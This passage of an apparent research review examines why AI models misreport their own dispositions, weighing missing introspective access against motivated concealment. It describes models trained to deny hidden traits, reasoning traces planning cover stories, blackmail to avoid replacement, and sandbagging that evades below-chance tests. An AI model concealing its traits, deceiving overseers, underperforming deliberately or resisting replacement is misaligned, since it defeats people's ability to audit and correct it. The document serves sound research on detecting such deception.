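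Each condition raises a doubt about whether these 56 models are like Model B. Sheshadri and colleagues infer that the models were aware of their traits from the confessions they made before the anti-confession training. That inference is strongest for the models trained on documents, which all confessed frequently. But those documents described PRISM-4, and the models may have been repeating the descriptions. Most of the models trained on conversations did not confess reliably even before the anti-confession training. Some did when the researchers wrote the opening words of the reply, and Shenoy and colleagues later got correct descriptions from 50 of the 56 models with an added component, so access is plausible for many of them.

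It is also uncertain whether the model's report departs from its disposition, because the confession rate records how often a model mentions or acknowledges its trait. Changing the subject lowers the rate as much as flatly denying the trait, but only the denial is a false report.

The greatest doubt is whether the models' denials depend on the consequences of admitting the trait. Training taught the models which replies to give under interrogation, using replies from another model's conversations, but it did not link concealment to any consequence of an admission. Trained denial is therefore the better default description. Some of the models may have generalized from the examples to an aim of keeping the trait secret, but only an experiment that varies the consequences of admitting it could show this.

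Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to make the models more honest by adding a vector to their activations, computed from the difference between honest and dishonest replies. An automated investigator identified the hidden trait in 22.3% of its runs with this tool, compared with 35.5% without it, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have. The result doesn't support the idea that the models were withholding a truth they would report if made more honest, although the vector may have captured honesty badly.

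### A model that uses a hint and then denies it

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, are a harder case. Unlike AuditBench, the chain of thought seems to show what information the model had when it wrote its report.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to exam questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept the cases in which the cue made a model switch its answer, and a second model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning model built on the same base. When the cue was a user's objection, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", the rate was close to 0% for every model. Models A and B yield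 in almost exactly this situation.

Such silence could be a habit. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, as a stand-in for the reward models that developers use in training, and it preferred the responses that hid the cue. A model trained on such scores could learn to leave cues out without considering any downside of admitting their influence.

Failing to mention an influence is also different from denying it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In one of its examples, a model first reasons that mercury is too viscous to carry a coin along. After a hint from a professor, it reasons that mercury has a very low viscosity and will carry the coin. The new reasoning shows the hint's effect without mentioning the hint.

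In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced this effect in reasoning that a hint had influenced but that never mentioned the hint. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, pasted each fragment into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue it 100 times. Across 40 problems, the model reached the hinted answer more often as the fragments got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider.

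If they are right, a model can have access to the hint in the prompt without access to the hint's influence. A model that then says "the hint didn't affect me" would be sincerely wrong, like Model A. To show motivated misreporting, an experiment has to establish that the model has access to the influence.

### Asking about the hint directly

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models. They mentioned a hint in their reasoning in 20.7% of trials, but when Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4% of them. Mehta concludes that the models omitted the hints deliberately.

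The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The follow-up question mentioned hints, suggested answers and metadata, and it came later in the same conversation, so a model could apparently look back at the original question and find the hint there. A model can also notice a hint without following it. In another condition, Mehta told models to look for hints, and they reported one in 68.2% of trials that contained none.

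The counts of outright denial, the case at issue here, are also inconsistent. The rates of "yes" allow for at most about 33 denials in the conditions where Mehta asked the follow-up question, yet the paper lists 317 trials in which a model followed a hint, did not mention it and then denied it.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a stronger design in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, because they put the reason itself into the model's reasoning. They asked the model for lists on which Einstein almost always appears, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into its reasoning telling it to leave Einstein out, for a reason that was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups have misused his name). When they asked the model why it had not mentioned him, they counted how often it gave the inserted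 reason as its own.

| Model | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Qwen3-235B provides the clearest comparison, because it left out the expected item more than 90% of the time whether the inserted reason was respectable or shameful. It could evidently report an inserted reason, since it usually reported the respectable one, but it usually gave another explanation when the reason was shameful. It therefore seems to have had access to the shameful reason, to have given a report that departed from it, and to have been sensitive to how bad an accurate report would look.

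The same numbers could still come from a habit of avoiding hateful statements, which models learn in training. A model that avoids repeating "I hate humans" may be avoiding the words, regardless of what an admission would lead to. The researchers also wrote the reason themselves, and it was an outburst unlike the model's usual text, so the model may not have treated it as its own reasoning. Showing that misreporting depends on the consequences of an admission would require keeping the extreme reason fixed and changing only those consequences.

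### What visible reasoning can show

Hao and colleagues print two of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts in response to the follow-up question. In one, the model recalls its resentment of humanity, plans a respectable cover story and adds that "the user must never know". In the other, it describes the omission as a deliberate provocation that now needs justifying and never admits to hiding anything. Both led to a false explanation, but a monitor searching for plans to deceive would find only the first.

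The first text is good evidence of access, because the true reason appears in it just before the false report. It is weaker evidence of how models behave without such an intervention. In these examples, the model had been told in the system prompt that its reasoning was private, and the inserted passage was written in the voice of someone who hates humans. A language model continuing that passage might write a scheming narrator because one fits the story, which would make the case close to role-play.

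Reasoning and answers also diverge when nobody writes the reasoning for the model. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for keywords related to the hint in 10,506 cases where one of 12 reasoning models had followed a misleading hint:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

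So in more than half the cases, information about the hint was available shortly before the answer, but the answer left it out. Keywords are a crude measure, since "source" or "pattern" can occur in a text for other reasons. Leaving out the hint is also not the same as denying it.

The differences between kinds of hint only partly support the explanation that models hide what looks bad. Hints from a leaked or unauthorized source appeared only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases, against 38.7% for a professor's opinion, which fits that explanation. But the highest figure, 72.2%, was for hints about the model's own earlier answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) words such a hint as a statement that the model selected this option in a previous conversation, which gives the model little to hide. Young suggests that the pattern is an artifact of training that rewards only final answers, rather than intentional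 deception.

When the reasoning states a motive, that motive may not be what drives the behaviour. Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which models blackmail someone who threatens to replace them, and their reasoning often mentions self-preservation. They removed such a statement, let the model continue, and repeated this until the idea no longer came back. This made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail. Researchers could apply the same check to a model that denies using a hint, by removing the sentence in which it decides to conceal the hint, along with any later versions of it, and counting how often the model still denies using the hint. If the rate stayed the same, the sentence would be evidence that the model had the information, but not that the stated motive caused the denial.

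## Generic self-descriptions and other errors that fit neither account

Missing access explains why Model A did not report the 40% figure, but not why it answered "never" instead of "sometimes" or "half the time". That answer likely comes from text about AI assistants in the model's training data. A model that draws on this text may give a generic self-description, a first-person report that describes AI assistants in general rather than that model in particular. Such a report can be partly right, because assistants have much in common. Even a model with introspective access could give one if it took the question to be about assistants in general.

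Other errors arise outside the model, for instance when a researcher asks one thing and tests another.

### Eight links between a question and a score

Blandfort and Pawar describe a self-prediction experiment as two branches that meet at the model's disposition. One branch runs from a researcher's question to an answer and then to a prediction, and the other runs from the disposition to behaviour and then to a score. The right-hand column below applies their eight links to a model that yields 40% of the time.

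| Link | What should happen | How it could fail for yielding |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The disposition exists, the same model answers and behaves, and asking doesn't change the behaviour | The developer retrains the model between the question and the test |
| L1 | The researcher turns what they want to know into a question | The question leaves out that the user insists on a particular wrong option |
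| L2 | The model interprets the question | It answers for AI assistants in general |
| L3 | The model gets information about its disposition | No such information arrives, as with Model A |
| L4 | The model turns the information into an answer | It replies "never" because the truth would count against it, as with Model B |
| L5 | The researcher turns the answer into a prediction | The researcher reads "rarely" as 0% |
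| L6 | The disposition produces behaviour in the test | The model recognizes a test and holds firm |
| L7 | A grader scores the behaviour | The grader counts a reworded answer as a changed one |

The prediction depends on L1 to L5, and the score depends on L6 and L7. If the assumptions at L0 hold, the branches share only the disposition, so a wrong prediction means that at least one link has lost information. Blandfort and Pawar claim to have listed every link, but not every way a link can fail. Several links can fail at once, and an assumption nobody has stated would be missing from L0.

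Even L3 and L4 include errors unlike those of Models A and B. At L3, a model can retrieve the right information but combine it badly. Blandfort and Pawar added this error after comparing their list with one from survey research. At L4, a model may try to report information it has and fail because the answer format has no room for it or because training has biased its replies.

### Why the transcript can't settle the cause

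Suppose a model answers "0%" for all 57 academic subjects. It may have confabulated, making up a plausible answer on the spot. It may be sincerely reporting a stable picture of itself that it learned from descriptions of AI. Or it may know its rates and lie about all of them in the same way. The text would be the same in each case, so Blandfort and Pawar classify an error only as finely as the evidence allows.

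Asking again does little to distinguish the three causes, because a language model given the same prompt tends to make up the same answer. The answers in their study were highly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95 between two halves of the repeated answers, and any of the three causes could produce that. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't help either, since the explanation could have the same causes.

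A lie should change with the stakes, while a second-hand self-description should change when the model is trained on different descriptions of AI assistants, even if its behaviour stays the same. A second-hand description should also fit other assistants about as well as it fits the model itself, which researchers can check without knowing the model's motives.

### Predictions about oneself and about AI in general

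Blandfort and Pawar ran this check on nine evaluations and twelve models. Seven of the evaluations cover demographic bias, yielding to users, exam accuracy, choosing answers that earn points but that the model believes are wrong, using forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and extreme scenarios involving blackmail or leaks. The other two come from a simulated airline help desk, where a model can break company policy or hand the customer to a human. Six of the models are small or medium-sized. The rest are three larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each counted twice, with and without reasoning.

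Each evaluation has 7 to 33 test conditions, such as academic subjects or customer requests. The researchers used separate data to choose the wording of the questions, and wrote down their main claims before scoring the test set. The table gives correlations averaged over models and evaluations.

| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
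| The model, asked about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself, averaged | +0.10 | +0.35 |

A model's direct self-report is therefore almost no help in predicting where it behaves worse. Including the exact test items in the question improves the prediction, but it helps just as much when the question is about AI agents in general. Dropping "you" from the question makes the prediction little or no worse, though the gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is too small to show that the general question is better.

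The +0.35 is less striking than it looks, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their individual errors. The average can be more accurate than a single model's answers even if no other model's answers are more accurate on their own. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. Answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them, only slightly above the +0.25 correlation with the behaviour of other models.

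A small advantage means little if the models all behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the reliable variation in a model's rates is specific to that model:

specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. The share is about 4% for exam accuracy, where the same subjects are hard for all models, so a model has little to report that is specific to it. The share is about 97% for breaking airline policy, but in that evaluation the model sees only the opening of a long interaction and may be unable to predict the rest.

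Demographic bias is the most informative case. The specific share is about 76%, and the test items fully define the situation, yet models' predictions about themselves and about AI in general both reached +0.26.

After removing what the other models' behaviour could explain, Blandfort and Pawar found that item-informed self-predictions still correlated with behaviour at +0.12, mostly from demographic bias and yielding. This may be a trace of self-knowledge, but it could also come from a way of reading the questions that the other models don't share.

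A further experiment suggests another source for such a trace. Models predicted how accurately another, named model would answer exam questions, and their predictions fitted their own accuracy (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question apparently makes a model partly work out its own answer, and that answer influences its prediction, whichever model the prediction is about. The model would then be using information about itself without reporting it as such. This result comes from the development data, and the related advantage for self-prediction on exam accuracy nearly vanished on the test set.

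One would expect models without introspective access to describe themselves generically. But generic answers don't rule out motivated misreporting, because a model could also hide a fault by describing a typical assistant.

### Why answers about "you" are more favourable

Models do give different predictions when the question is about "you" rather than AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves when given only a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves, so they don't just give lower numbers whenever a question says "you".

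A lower answer is not always less accurate. On the evaluation that rewards wrong answers, self-reports were on average 2 points below the measured rates, while answers about AI in general were 31 points above them. Across all nine evaluations, the average size of the error was 25 points for self-reports and 27 for general answers. The shift therefore shows that the two questions get different answers, but gives little evidence about which answer is true.

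Motivated misreporting would produce such a shift, since only the answer about "you" could be an admission. But the word "you" may also change how a model interprets the question. "Would you cheat?" sounds like a request for a policy, whereas "How often do AI assistants cheat?" is a request for a frequency. "I would not" is a reasonable statement of policy even from someone who sometimes cheats. The prompts asked for a number out of 100 in both cases, but a model could still answer the question about "you" with its policy and write 0.

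Blandfort and Pawar compared wordings to see what the subject of the question does. They varied whether the description of the situation addressed the model as "you" and, separately, whether the final question did. These are the results for six models that saw only a description:

| Description | Final question | Correlation with behaviour | Answers of exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About "you" | About "you" | +0.11 | 72% |
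| About "you" | About a typical capable assistant | +0.19 | 49% |
| About an AI assistant | About "you" | +0.07 | 75% |
| About an AI assistant | About a typical capable assistant | +0.06 | 54% |

Changing the subject of the final question was enough to remove many of the zeros under either description, but it did not reliably improve the match with behaviour. The correlation rose in the upper pair of rows but stayed the same in the lower pair, where the description no longer mentions "you".

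The replies themselves fit the policy explanation. Blandfort and Pawar read the items on which a model's two answers differed most. When asked about itself, the model typically wrote that it would not do such a thing and answered 0, but when asked about a typical assistant, it reasoned about how such systems react to a confident user and gave an estimate. But these were the most extreme cases, and a model hiding its true rate could also write "I would not".

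Results from the forbidden-tools evaluation also make self-protection less likely as the main cause. Six models answered the same questions about one another by name, and they denied the behaviour for every named model, including those of competing companies. A model protecting itself would have no obvious reason to deny it for other models, but a habit of denying bad behaviour for any particular system would explain these answers.

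The researchers also tested whether the shift contains any information about the individual model. If the word "you" prompted models to use self-knowledge, a model's answer about itself should be higher, relative to its answer about assistants in general, in cases where it yields more often than other models (say, 40% of the time versus 20%) than in cases where it yields less often. They found no such relationship under any wording, with correlations between −0.03 and +0.05. This is evidence against the idea that a model knows its rates and misreports each one slightly, but not against the idea that it knows its rates and always answers 0.

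Models' predictions about themselves also depend on how the question describes the behaviour. When the prompt explained that the points went to a wrong answer, the average rate a Gemini model predicted for itself fell from 75% to 0%, and a DeepSeek model's fell from 44% to 8%. The models may have become more reluctant to admit something that now sounded like cheating, or the explanation may have corrected a misunderstanding of the question.

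The favourable shift therefore does not by itself indicate motivated misreporting, because policy answers and trained denial would produce it too. To check for policy answers, a researcher could ask separately what the model's policy is and how often it actually does the behaviour. A model that had confused the two questions could then answer "I try never to do this" to the first and "about 40%" to the second. Blandfort and Pawar tried questions that let a model admit a fault deniably, and these revealed no general hidden self-knowledge.

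### Reports that are reversed or out of date

A report can contain information about a disposition and still be wrong. Blandfort and Pawar found that some models rate themselves as firm in exactly the subjects where they yield most. A researcher who finds this pattern in some subjects can reverse the model's ratings for the rest, which can improve the predictions. The correlation rose from +0.23 to +0.35 for one kind of question, in which a model reads test items and says which of two situations is more likely to make it yield.

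Neither Model A nor Model B gives reversed ratings, because both answer "never" for every subject, which leaves no order to reverse. Blandfort and Pawar interpret the reversal as a sign that the model has information about its behaviour but garbles it when reporting. A model with no access to its own behaviour could also give reversed ratings if it assumed that it yields most in hard subjects but actually yielded most in easy ones. The effect is also limited, because reversing the ratings did not help for most methods and evaluations.

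Further training can make a correct report out of date. Suppose a model accurately reports that it shows an undesirable behaviour 40% of the time, and its developer then trains the rate down to 10%. If the model still says 40%, it strictly lacks access to its new rate. But it once had the right figure, and the error now makes it look worse than it is, which a model trying to look good would avoid. Something like this happened when Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on records of its own behaviour. The training also changed that behaviour, and the model partly described what it used to do.

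Some of the best evidence that self-descriptions can follow a change in behaviour comes from *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). It studied models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Across 15 models, including the originals and versions that further training had made safer again, the harmful intentions a model expressed had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how harmful it was. After the corrective training, self-assessments moved back towards those of the original models. But the changes were large and general, and a model that writes malicious text on every topic may also write it when the topic is itself. Its self-report would then be another example of the behaviour, and would be accurate without any introspective access.

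### Training that removes access

A developer who punishes admissions during training could also turn Model B into something like Model A. The training might leave the path from the information to the answer intact and change only the final word. Or it might weaken that path until the information no longer reaches the answer under any conditions. The model would answer "never" in both cases, but in the second, a promise of no consequences would not restore the true answer, and the model would no longer have access by the definition used for Model B.

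The AuditBench models, which researchers trained not to confess, might be examples of either missing introspective access or motivated misreporting. A component added later got correct descriptions from most of them, but it may have created a new way to reach the information instead of restoring the old one.

A cleaner test would start with a model that reports a trait accurately, train it not to admit the trait, and question it at several points during training, both under pressure and with nothing at stake. If the model stopped admitting the trait under pressure before it stopped reporting it accurately with nothing at stake, that would suggest that it first learned to conceal the trait and then lost access to it.

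### Questionnaires compared with behaviour

Other studies from 2026 use questionnaires like those psychologists give people. They mostly find the same gap between report and behaviour, and the exceptions help identify its causes.

One possible cause is that human personality tests ask about traits that language models don't have. To rule this out, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used 300 new questions about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, and 151 people read samples of the models' writing and rated the models on the same traits.

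The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Only verbosity showed some agreement, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that could be due to chance.

Blandfort and Pawar compare situations within a model, whereas these correlations compare one model with another. The models gave very stable answers that differed from one another, so they weren't all reciting the same generic description of an assistant, but each model's description of itself was mostly wrong. Contreras suggests that post-training shapes how a model describes itself without making the description match its behavior.

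A questionnaire can also fail to predict behaviour because its statements are too unlike the situations in the test. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) addressed this by deriving the test scenarios from the questionnaire's statements. Across 25 models and four traits, self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly.

### When reports and behaviour agree

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that models' self-reports matched their behaviour better when the questions were more specific. They asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task, then gave them the task in the same conversation. For risk-taking, yielding to others and honesty about confidence, the answers correlated with behaviour at +0.40 on average, about as well as people's intentions predict their behaviour. A standard test of five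 broad personality traits predicted almost nothing.

The correlations measure whether changes to the prompt and sampling settings that raise a model's report also raise the behaviour. The report was still in the conversation during the task, so the model could have been following what it had just written. To check, they put the questions and the task in separate conversations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
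|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Yielding to others | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For yielding, the agreement disappeared. The models' reports were fairly similar in the two settings (+0.59), but their behaviour in one setting was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). So answering the questions had changed how the models behaved, which violates one of the assumptions at L0. An accurate prediction obtained this way is not evidence of access. Honesty is the better candidate for access, since most of its correlation remained. Across all tasks, however, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation.

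Models' reports about implicit bias are also reversed. Models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias later gave more stereotyped answers, even in a separate conversation. If models lacked access to their bias, or always gave the same false answer, their reports should not correlate with their behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues think the report and the behaviour have a common origin in training, which would let one predict the other without the model knowing anything about its bias.

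Asking a question can also alter the state it asks about. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight open models rate states such as how happy or interested they were from 0 to 9 during conversations, and used probes to measure the same states. Asking for a rating moved the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last reply moved it just as much. The ratings were only weakly related to the reading before the question, and more strongly to the reading after it. They were also related to the models' ratings of how the user felt, almost as closely as to their ratings of how "the assistant" seemed. The study measured passing states, not stable dispositions, in models of at most 27 billion parameters. But it shows that a report can depend on a real internal state other than the one the researcher wanted to know about.

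Stated preferences sometimes predict behaviour very well. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five leading models which of 72 entities they preferred and, in separate queries, which ones a user should donate to. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they liked less. But when correct answers to reading questions would earn money for an entity, the models' preferences had mixed effects on their accuracy. Preferences had no detectable effect on long tasks.

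Advice about donations is close to a second statement of the same preference, so strong agreement between the two is unsurprising. The result also doesn't show how much of each ranking is specific to one model. If all five models prefer the same charities, another model's ranking might predict the advice equally well. Blandfort and Pawar criticize earlier work on stated preferences for lacking that comparison. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) likewise found a gap between preferences and behaviour in seven models, although a ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted 94.4% of its other choices between outcomes.

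The answers a model is allowed to give can also create or remove agreement between its stated values and its choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with how they chose between the same values in dilemmas. When both parts forced a choice, the rank correlation for Llama-3.1-405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions and the researchers excluded those answers. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because few clear choices remained. A forced choice can make a model state a preference it doesn't have, which looks like a false self-report but involves neither concealment nor a failure of introspective access.

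A model's reports could also differ from its behaviour because it computes the two separately. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tested this in four models by adding vectors to their activations. The directions that changed what the models reported about risk were nearly at right angles to those that changed the risks they took, so changing a model's reports could leave its behaviour unaffected, and vice versa. That fits missing access, since whatever drives the behaviour would then not drive the report. But a model that knew its attitude to risk and had learned to give a fixed answer about it could show the same separation.

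## Why the accuracy of reports cannot separate the two causes

Either missing access or motivated misreporting could produce a gap between what an AI model reports and what it does, and measuring the gap more precisely would not show which one did. A small mathematical model can illustrate why, though it leaves out much of what real systems do.

Suppose researchers have one group of language models with a trait, such as often giving up correct answers, and a second group without the trait but otherwise alike. They ask every model whether it has the trait. Three probabilities determine the answers:

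- *a* is access, the probability that information about the trait reaches the process that writes the report.
- *w* is willingness, the probability that a model with access to a trait admits it when asked.
- *g* is the probability that a model without access says "yes" anyway, for instance because it thinks most AI assistants have the trait.

A model with the trait can say "yes" because it has access and is willing, or because it lacks access and happens to guess "yes". Its admission rate is therefore

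*H* = *aw* + (1 − *a*)*g*

A model without the trait says "yes" only if it lacks access and guesses wrong:

*F* = (1 − *a*)*g*

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives

*H* − *F* = *aw*

This difference measures discrimination, or how well the reports separate models that have the trait from models that don't. It depends on access and willingness only through their product, so a low value can mean little access, little willingness, or a partial lack of both.

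The derivation assumes that access and guessing are the same in both groups, and that a model either has the information or doesn't. It also assumes that a model without the trait answers honestly when it has access. But such a model might try to please the questioner by confessing to a fault it knows it doesn't have. If it does this with probability *c*, the difference becomes *a*(*w* − *c*), which adds a third unknown. Something like this may have happened when Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make their AuditBench models more honest and the models confessed to faults they didn't have.

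### Two models with the same scores

Suppose now that Models A and B sometimes admit that they yield, instead of always denying it, and that each has a counterpart that doesn't yield. Model A has access 30% of the time and always reports what it finds. Model B has access 90% of the time but admits the trait in only a third of those cases. Without access, Model A rarely guesses "yes" (*g* = 0.1), while Model B usually does (*g* = 0.7).

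| Case | *a* | *w* | *g* | *H* | *F* | *H* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Model A, no cost to admitting | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Model B, no cost to admitting | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Model A, more inclined to say "yes" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

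The first two rows have identical results. If half of the models tested have the trait, both kinds give the right answer 65% of the time. Asking more questions would only make the estimates of 0.37 and 0.07 more precise. Those figures are compatible with any level of access from 0.30 to 0.93. Willingness reaches its maximum of 1 at the lower limit, and the guessing rate reaches its maximum of 1 at the upper limit.

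Changing the penalty for admitting the trait separates the two models. If the penalty is removed, so that *w* = 1, Model B's admission rate rises from 0.37 to 0.97. Model A's rate stays the same because it was already reporting all the information it had.

In the last row, the only change to Model A is that it says "yes" more often when it doesn't know, perhaps because training rewarded admissions. Its admission rate nearly doubles, from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers who tested only models with the trait could easily and wrongly conclude that it had been concealing something. Testing the counterparts without the trait would reveal the error, because their false admissions rise by just as much. Discrimination remains 0.30 and overall accuracy 65%.

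Better discrimination doesn't prove that willingness has been restored either. If Model A gained access to the trait, say from a record of its past conversations, and *a* rose to 0.9, its discrimination would also reach 0.90. In this simple model, the one clue to whether access or willingness has changed is the rate of false admissions, which falls with more access (from 0.07 to 0.01 for Model A) but doesn't change with more willingness. That clue is reliable only if *g* stays fixed.

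### Scores below chance

Researchers can get rid of the unknown guessing rate by offering *k* options, of which exactly one is true, and making the model choose. A model with no information then picks the true option with probability 1/*k*, provided that all the options look equally plausible to it. Suppose also that a model with access that withholds the truth always picks one of the false options. Its accuracy is

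accuracy = *aw* + (1 − *a*)/*k*

and its distance from chance is

accuracy − 1/*k* = *a*(*w* − 1/*k*)

If the model has any access, its score falls below chance exactly when *w* is less than 1/*k*. A model can't reliably score below chance without information about the correct answer.

With two options, Model A would score 65% and Model B 35%, so the test would separate two models that a yes-or-no question could not. Adding options makes the criterion harder to meet. With three options, Model B's willingness of 1/3 is exactly at the threshold, so it would score 33.3%, the same as a model with no access, even though it has access 90% of the time. With ten options, it would score 31%, far above the chance rate of 10%.

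Psychologists use this reasoning to detect feigned memory loss, in a procedure called symptom validity testing. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) reports that the procedure was first used to check claims of hearing loss. In a criminal case, the examiner writes two-choice questions about details that only the police and the offender could know. Someone with real amnesia should get about half of them right.

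Jelicic describes a man who said he had no memory of killing his girlfriend. Forensic scientists had reconstructed the crime, and the examiner wrote 25 two-option questions from their findings. Ten forensic psychologists who didn't know the answers then marked the option they found more plausible, and the examiner dropped five questions on which one option stood out. The man got 14 of the remaining 20 wrong. Someone who guesses will get at least that many wrong just under 6% of the time, so the score alone was suggestive at best. That 6% is not the probability that his amnesia was genuine, which also depends on how common feigning is and how feigners answer. The court did not believe him, but it also had other evidence, including a questionnaire on which he reported many implausible symptoms.

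A score at chance is much less informative than a score below chance. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that the below-chance criterion clears about 95% of genuine cases in laboratory studies but identifies only 40% to 60% of people told to feign. Suppose 50 of 100 claimants are feigning and the test identifies half of them. Then 25 feigners and about 48 genuine claimants pass, so roughly one in three of those who pass is feigning.

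The feigners who pass have mostly worked out how the test works. About 40% of feigners avoid the correct answers, as the criterion requires, but 45% to 50% deliberately mix right and wrong answers so as to look like someone guessing. In the formula, a withholding model that does this picks the true option with probability 1/*k* instead of never. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = *aw* + (1 − *aw*)/*k*

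and access and willingness once again appear only as a product. If *w* is zero, the score is exactly at chance whether the model has complete access or none.

People are bad at imitating chance, and Orthey and colleagues tried to use this to detect feigning. They asked 73 people with normal colour vision to feign red-green colour blindness through 100 trials in which they had to pick the green square, and compared them with simulated guessers. In the plain version of the test, the number of correct answers barely separated the two groups. By that measure, a randomly chosen feigner looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen guesser 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Counting how often people switched between right and wrong answers raised this to 69%, because people who try to look random switch too often. In another version, the squares varied in faintness, which should make no difference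 to someone who can't tell the colours apart. Even so, 27.8% of feigners gave answers that depended on faintness, compared with 5% of simulated guessers.

### The criterion applied to language models

Cacioli (2026, *Below-Chance Blindness*) tried the below-chance criterion on three small language models. The models answered ten-option exam questions in four subjects and had to reply with a single letter. When Cacioli told them to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker models, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below the chance rate of 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

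Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction to underperform, even though they could avoid correct answers. Qwen scored 54.6% on economics when answering normally and 54.8% when told to underperform, but only 2.4% when told to pick the option least likely to be correct. With this more specific instruction, the two models scored below 10% in seven of eight cases across the four subjects.

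Llama-3-8B did follow the instruction to underperform, but it used a cruder method, choosing E or F for 58% of its answers whatever the question. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points. Favouring certain letters pulls a score towards chance but not reliably below it, much as mixing answers does for a human feigner. Cacioli suggests looking instead for shifts in the letters a model chooses, although that requires a sample of its honest answers for comparison.

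These models were following an instruction to do badly, with nothing at stake for them, and the questions tested their knowledge of physics or law, not of themselves. Larger models might follow the instruction by avoiding correct answers. But the experiment shows that a model told to underperform can fail to score below chance even when it knows the correct answers and is able to avoid them.

Applying the test to dispositions instead of exam questions creates a harder problem. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it yields 5% or 40% of the time. Model A, in its original form, has no access to its rate, but it will probably choose 5% because that sounds more like a good assistant. If the less flattering option is usually correct, Model A will score far below chance without concealing anything. Reversed self-ratings, which Blandfort and Pawar found for some models, could also put a score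 below chance.

The criterion therefore needs options that look equally plausible to someone who doesn't know the answer, which is why the examiner in Jelicic's case consulted a panel. A researcher could show the same pairs of options to a panel of other language models and drop any pair on which they agree. Asking whether a model yields more in law or in algebra might pass that check, but a model has less reason to conceal the answer.

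### The precedent of implicit attitudes

Psychologists have long argued over whether poor agreement between reports and behaviour means that people lack introspective access. The argument concerns the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people use two keys to sort pictures and words as fast as they can. Someone who is faster when White faces share a key with positive words than when Black faces do gets a score that indicates a preference for White people. Researchers call this an implicit evaluation, and they call an answer to a direct question about the same groups an explicit evaluation.

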